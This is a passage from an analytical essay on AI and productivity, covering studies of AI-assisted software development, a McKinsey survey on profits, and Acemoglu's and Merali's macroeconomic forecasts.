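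GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, so a run 100 times larger would cost $4 billion at the same prices. Anthropic thinks knowledge workers produce $40 trillion each year, and 1 percent of that is $400 billion. A gain of 13 percent, or even 1 percent, could therefore repay a run that large if enough people used the model.

The extrapolation is uncertain, though. For consultants, analysts and managers, the 95 percent range for a hundredfold increase in compute runs from 30 percent less time to 12 percent more. The result for translators is more certain, but the models in that experiment spanned only a little over two orders of magnitude of compute, so extending the trend by another two would roughly double the range. Developers had also changed their methods by 2025, and DeepSeek-R1 outscored GPT-4.5 with a small fraction of its training compute.

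The person also still has to do part of each task. If someone needs 10 of the 26 minutes to read the instructions and check the answer, no model can get the task below 10 minutes while that person remains responsible for it. But a model that could take over a whole project would save far more time than the trend implies, and tasks of under an hour can't show that.

### From written code to released software

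The work produced in these experiments did not have to fit into the rest of a company's business. Software is a good place to study work that does, because programmers record every stage. They save changes to the code as a "commit" and submit a set of commits as a "pull request", which colleagues review before merging it into the main code. Later they publish the finished version as a "release".

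*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Conditions were nearly ideal because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

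The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase may have had causes other than AI. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. They estimated that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46.

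Even 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted the tools, put the average gain at 14 to 18 percent. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total number of pull requests, so the extra ones were not just padding. Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. That brought the cost per pull request to about $19, more than ten times what it was in July 2025 but still small next to a programmer's salary.

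The bigger burden fell on reviewers. The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The company turned to AI to fill the gap. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. People also commented on fewer of them. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but this measure misses faults that take months to appear.

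In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain reaches the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone. Developers who used all three made 180 percent more commits, worked on 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases.

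The table gives the gains at each stage for the first two generations separately. The last column shows what a simple formula predicts for autocomplete.

| Stage | Agents working alongside | Autocomplete | Formula for autocomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% | 228% | Starting point |
| Files changed | 187% | 51% | 55% |
| Commits | 109% | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 65% | 11% | 19% |
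| Projects | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 20% | 10% | 9% |

The formula describes a chain in which each stage combines the work from the stage before with human effort:

output = (0.75 × *U*^(−3) + 0.25 × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

*U* is the amount of work arriving from the previous stage and *H* is the human effort at the current one, both relative to their levels before AI. If *U* doubles and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 43 percent. If *U* grows without limit, the first term disappears and output rises by only 59 percent. The exponent of −3 means that extra code is a poor substitute for the people who test it, review it and decide what to publish. The next stage receives this smaller gain as its *U* and loses part of it in the same way.

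Demirer and colleagues call this model highly stylised, and they chose its two constants to fit the five results in the autocomplete column. It still gives a plausible explanation of where the gain is lost. However, it underestimates the gains that agents brought in files, commits and pull requests, probably because agents help with those stages too. If later tools can also test and review code reliably, less of the gain will be lost.

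Software users showed even less sign of a gain. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together got no more use in their first three months than those from earlier months had, and the same was true of Google's Android and Chrome stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people don't have the time to find them.

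These results cover only public code and public apps, and the gain may be larger in software that companies write for themselves. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) also found a wide gap between how much code AI writes and how much extra work results. It estimated that AI writes 29 percent of the Python functions that US programmers produce, but that it had increased their code contributions by only 3.6 percent.

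### Better models or more practice

A forecaster who starts from training budgets needs to know whether developers' gains come from better models or from learning to use them. The two studies of programmers suggest different answers. One, by He and colleagues, found that output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI and then kept rising with the amount of use. But the models were improving at the same time. The researchers tested for a jump in output at each new model and found one just as large in August 2025, when no new model came out, so they could not separate the two causes.

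Demirer and colleagues studied people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gain levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same, showed no such rise. This suggests that better models matter more than practice, although directing an agent probably takes more practice than accepting a suggested line of code.

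If Demirer and colleagues are right, better models make programmers more productive, as forecasters in 2020 expected. The evidence doesn't show that more training compute caused the gain, because Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train these models.

### Why profits have not followed

The consulting firm McKinsey surveys companies about AI every year. For its latest report, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,719 people in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business, and 80 percent of those who used it in their own work said it made them more productive. But only 37 percent said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. IT Brief Australia reports that the figure was 39 percent the year before. Only about 6 percent said AI had a significant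 effect and accounted for at least 5 percent of operating profit.

These are respondents' opinions, and people can be wrong about their own productivity. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI slowed experienced open-source programmers by 19 percent, though with tools from early 2025. But even a real gain can fail to reach profits in several ways:

- Employees may spend the time they save on other things, or wait for colleagues who work no faster than before.
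- The tools cost money. About 20 percent of respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.
- Competitors may use the same tools and cut their prices, so that customers get the benefit.

In the last case the economy gains even though the firm does not. Profit is therefore a poor measure of AI's total value, and a flat 37 percent does not prove that companies get nothing for their money. In the same survey, 32 percent said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI. That saves the organisation money but means the software vendor loses a sale.

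Respondents also expected change to come faster than it did. In the 2025 survey, 32 percent predicted that AI would reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, only about half that share reported a reduction.

The gap between individual and company results supports Finnveden's critic, who doubted in 2020 that better test scores would mean more paid work. But the delays so far may be due more to slow reorganisation than to any lasting limit.

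### Small and large forecasts from the same formula

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, made the best-known forecast of small gains, which he first circulated in 2024. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a result called Hulten's theorem. In its simplest form it states:

productivity gain = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

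This gain is in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and equipment used to produce it. A country that produces more only because it has more machines does not raise its total factor productivity.

Merali used the same formula with different inputs in both his papers.

| Input | Acemoglu | Merali, 2024 | Merali, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could help with | 19.9% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
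| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 61.2% | 175.1% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.9% | 19.9% |

Acemoglu's first two inputs mean that AI affects 4.6 percent of all tasks, and the other two give an average cost saving of 15 percent on those tasks. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of 0.7 percent, close to the 0.71 percent that Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes from his first draft. A later version of the paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, puts the gain at no more than 0.66 percent. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high because the early studies looked at tasks that are easy to learn. He expects smaller savings on tasks where the right decision depends on context and nobody can measure success objectively.

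Goldman Sachs had published a much higher forecast in 2023, estimating that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years. Its economists assumed that AI could automate about a quarter of all work. Replacing the 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's formula with a quarter, and changing nothing else, raises his result from 0.7 to 3.8 percent. Most of the difference between the two forecasts therefore comes from their different assumptions about how much work AI can do.

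Acemoglu's 23 percent is probably too low for language models, because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to install cameras and other equipment. Merali notes that running the models for his whole translation experiment cost less than a dollar. Raising the 23 percent to 100 percent and keeping Acemoglu's other inputs gives a gain of 3.1 percent. But Merali's assumption of 100 percent is too generous, because a cheap tool can still take more than ten years to spread, and the more capable agents cost much more.

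The saving on labour is harder to judge. Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average of 14 percent from a call centre and 40 percent from a writing experiment, both with early models. In 2024 Merali reasoned that the savings would grow with training compute and extended his translation results to a model of 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030. Such a model would use 100,000 times the compute of the largest models in his experiment, and five times that of the largest run Epoch AI considered probably feasible by then.

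His 2025 forecast has more serious problems. It starts from a finding that access to a model raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent, then assumes the time per task falls by 8 percent a year for five years. Together, these raise workers' productivity by 175 percent.

The 81 percent figure is doubtful. It measures the gain against predicted earnings for one reference group, and measured against the control group's simple average, the gain was 50 percent. The average time per task fell by only 6 percent, which is not statistically significant. Earnings per minute probably rose much more than 6 percent because a few people who finished very quickly have a large effect on the average.

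The 175 percent productivity gain corresponds to a cost saving of 64 percent, because a worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36 percent of the time for each task. Using 64 instead of 175 percent lowers the forecast from 19.9 to 7.2 percent, and starting from 50 instead of 81 percent lowers it further, to 6.4 percent. Even this is only a rough guide, because the formula works best for small changes.

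The studies of programmers help explain why such different inputs can each seem reasonable. The 180 percent increase in commits is close to Merali's 175 percent. The 30 percent increase in releases implies that each release took 23 percent less labour, close to Acemoglu's 27 percent. National output depends on finished goods and services, so Acemoglu's figure fits software better so far, although agents have begun to speed up the later stages of development too.

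Neither economist's formula includes faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that this is Acemoglu's biggest omission, and that even a moderate shift towards computing in research could double productivity growth. Merali says that faster research could push the gain well above his own estimate. If AI speeds up invention across many fields, a forecast that adds up savings on today's tasks will be far too low. But a forecaster would need separate evidence for that effect, because we can infer little about faster invention from the time saved on a consultant's report.

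### What national statistics can show

Spread evenly over ten years, the gain Acemoglu forecasts would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. A 7 percent gain would add about 0.7 points, and Merali's 20 percent would add 1.8. Growth in US output per hour often changes by more than a point from year to year, so the effect Acemoglu expects would be too small to notice. An extra 1.8 points would be easy to notice if it lasted for several years, but the gains may not be spread evenly.

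The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He and colleagues note that computers raised productivity only after a delay, once companies had reorganised their work and employees had learned new skills. If AI follows the same pattern, weak productivity figures in 2026 would not refute the higher forecasts. Strong figures would not confirm them, because output per hour can also rise when firms lay off their least productive workers or when business shifts towards industries that produce more per hour. Better evidence would be a lasting rise in output per hour in the industries that use AI most, with little change in similar industries that use it less.

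Building data centres raises GDP even if nobody uses them, which makes the gains from AI harder to measure from GDP. The four largest American spenders planned to raise their capital spending by about $315 billion in 2026, about 1 percent of US GDP. GDP includes investment but excludes imports, and much of this money goes on chips from abroad. If all the building took place in the United States and half the extra money went on imports, the increase would add about half a percentage point to GDP growth that year.

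That contribution depends on spending continuing to rise. If the companies spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, the direct contribution to growth would be zero, even though they would build just as much. Construction adds equipment as well as output, so it does little for total factor productivity. A year of strong growth from building data centres is therefore no evidence against Acemoglu's forecast. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) points out that spending on this scale makes sense only if the companies that buy computing services eventually become more productive.

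Developers' revenue does not directly measure the gain either. When a law firm pays Anthropic $1 million for Claude, the payment adds $1 million to Anthropic's contribution to GDP and takes the same amount off the law firm's, because statisticians subtract what a firm buys from other businesses. GDP rises only if the law firm then does more work, or does the same work with fewer people and the others find productive jobs elsewhere. If someone uses a free chatbot to answer a tax question instead of paying an accountant, measured GDP may even fall, although that person is better off.
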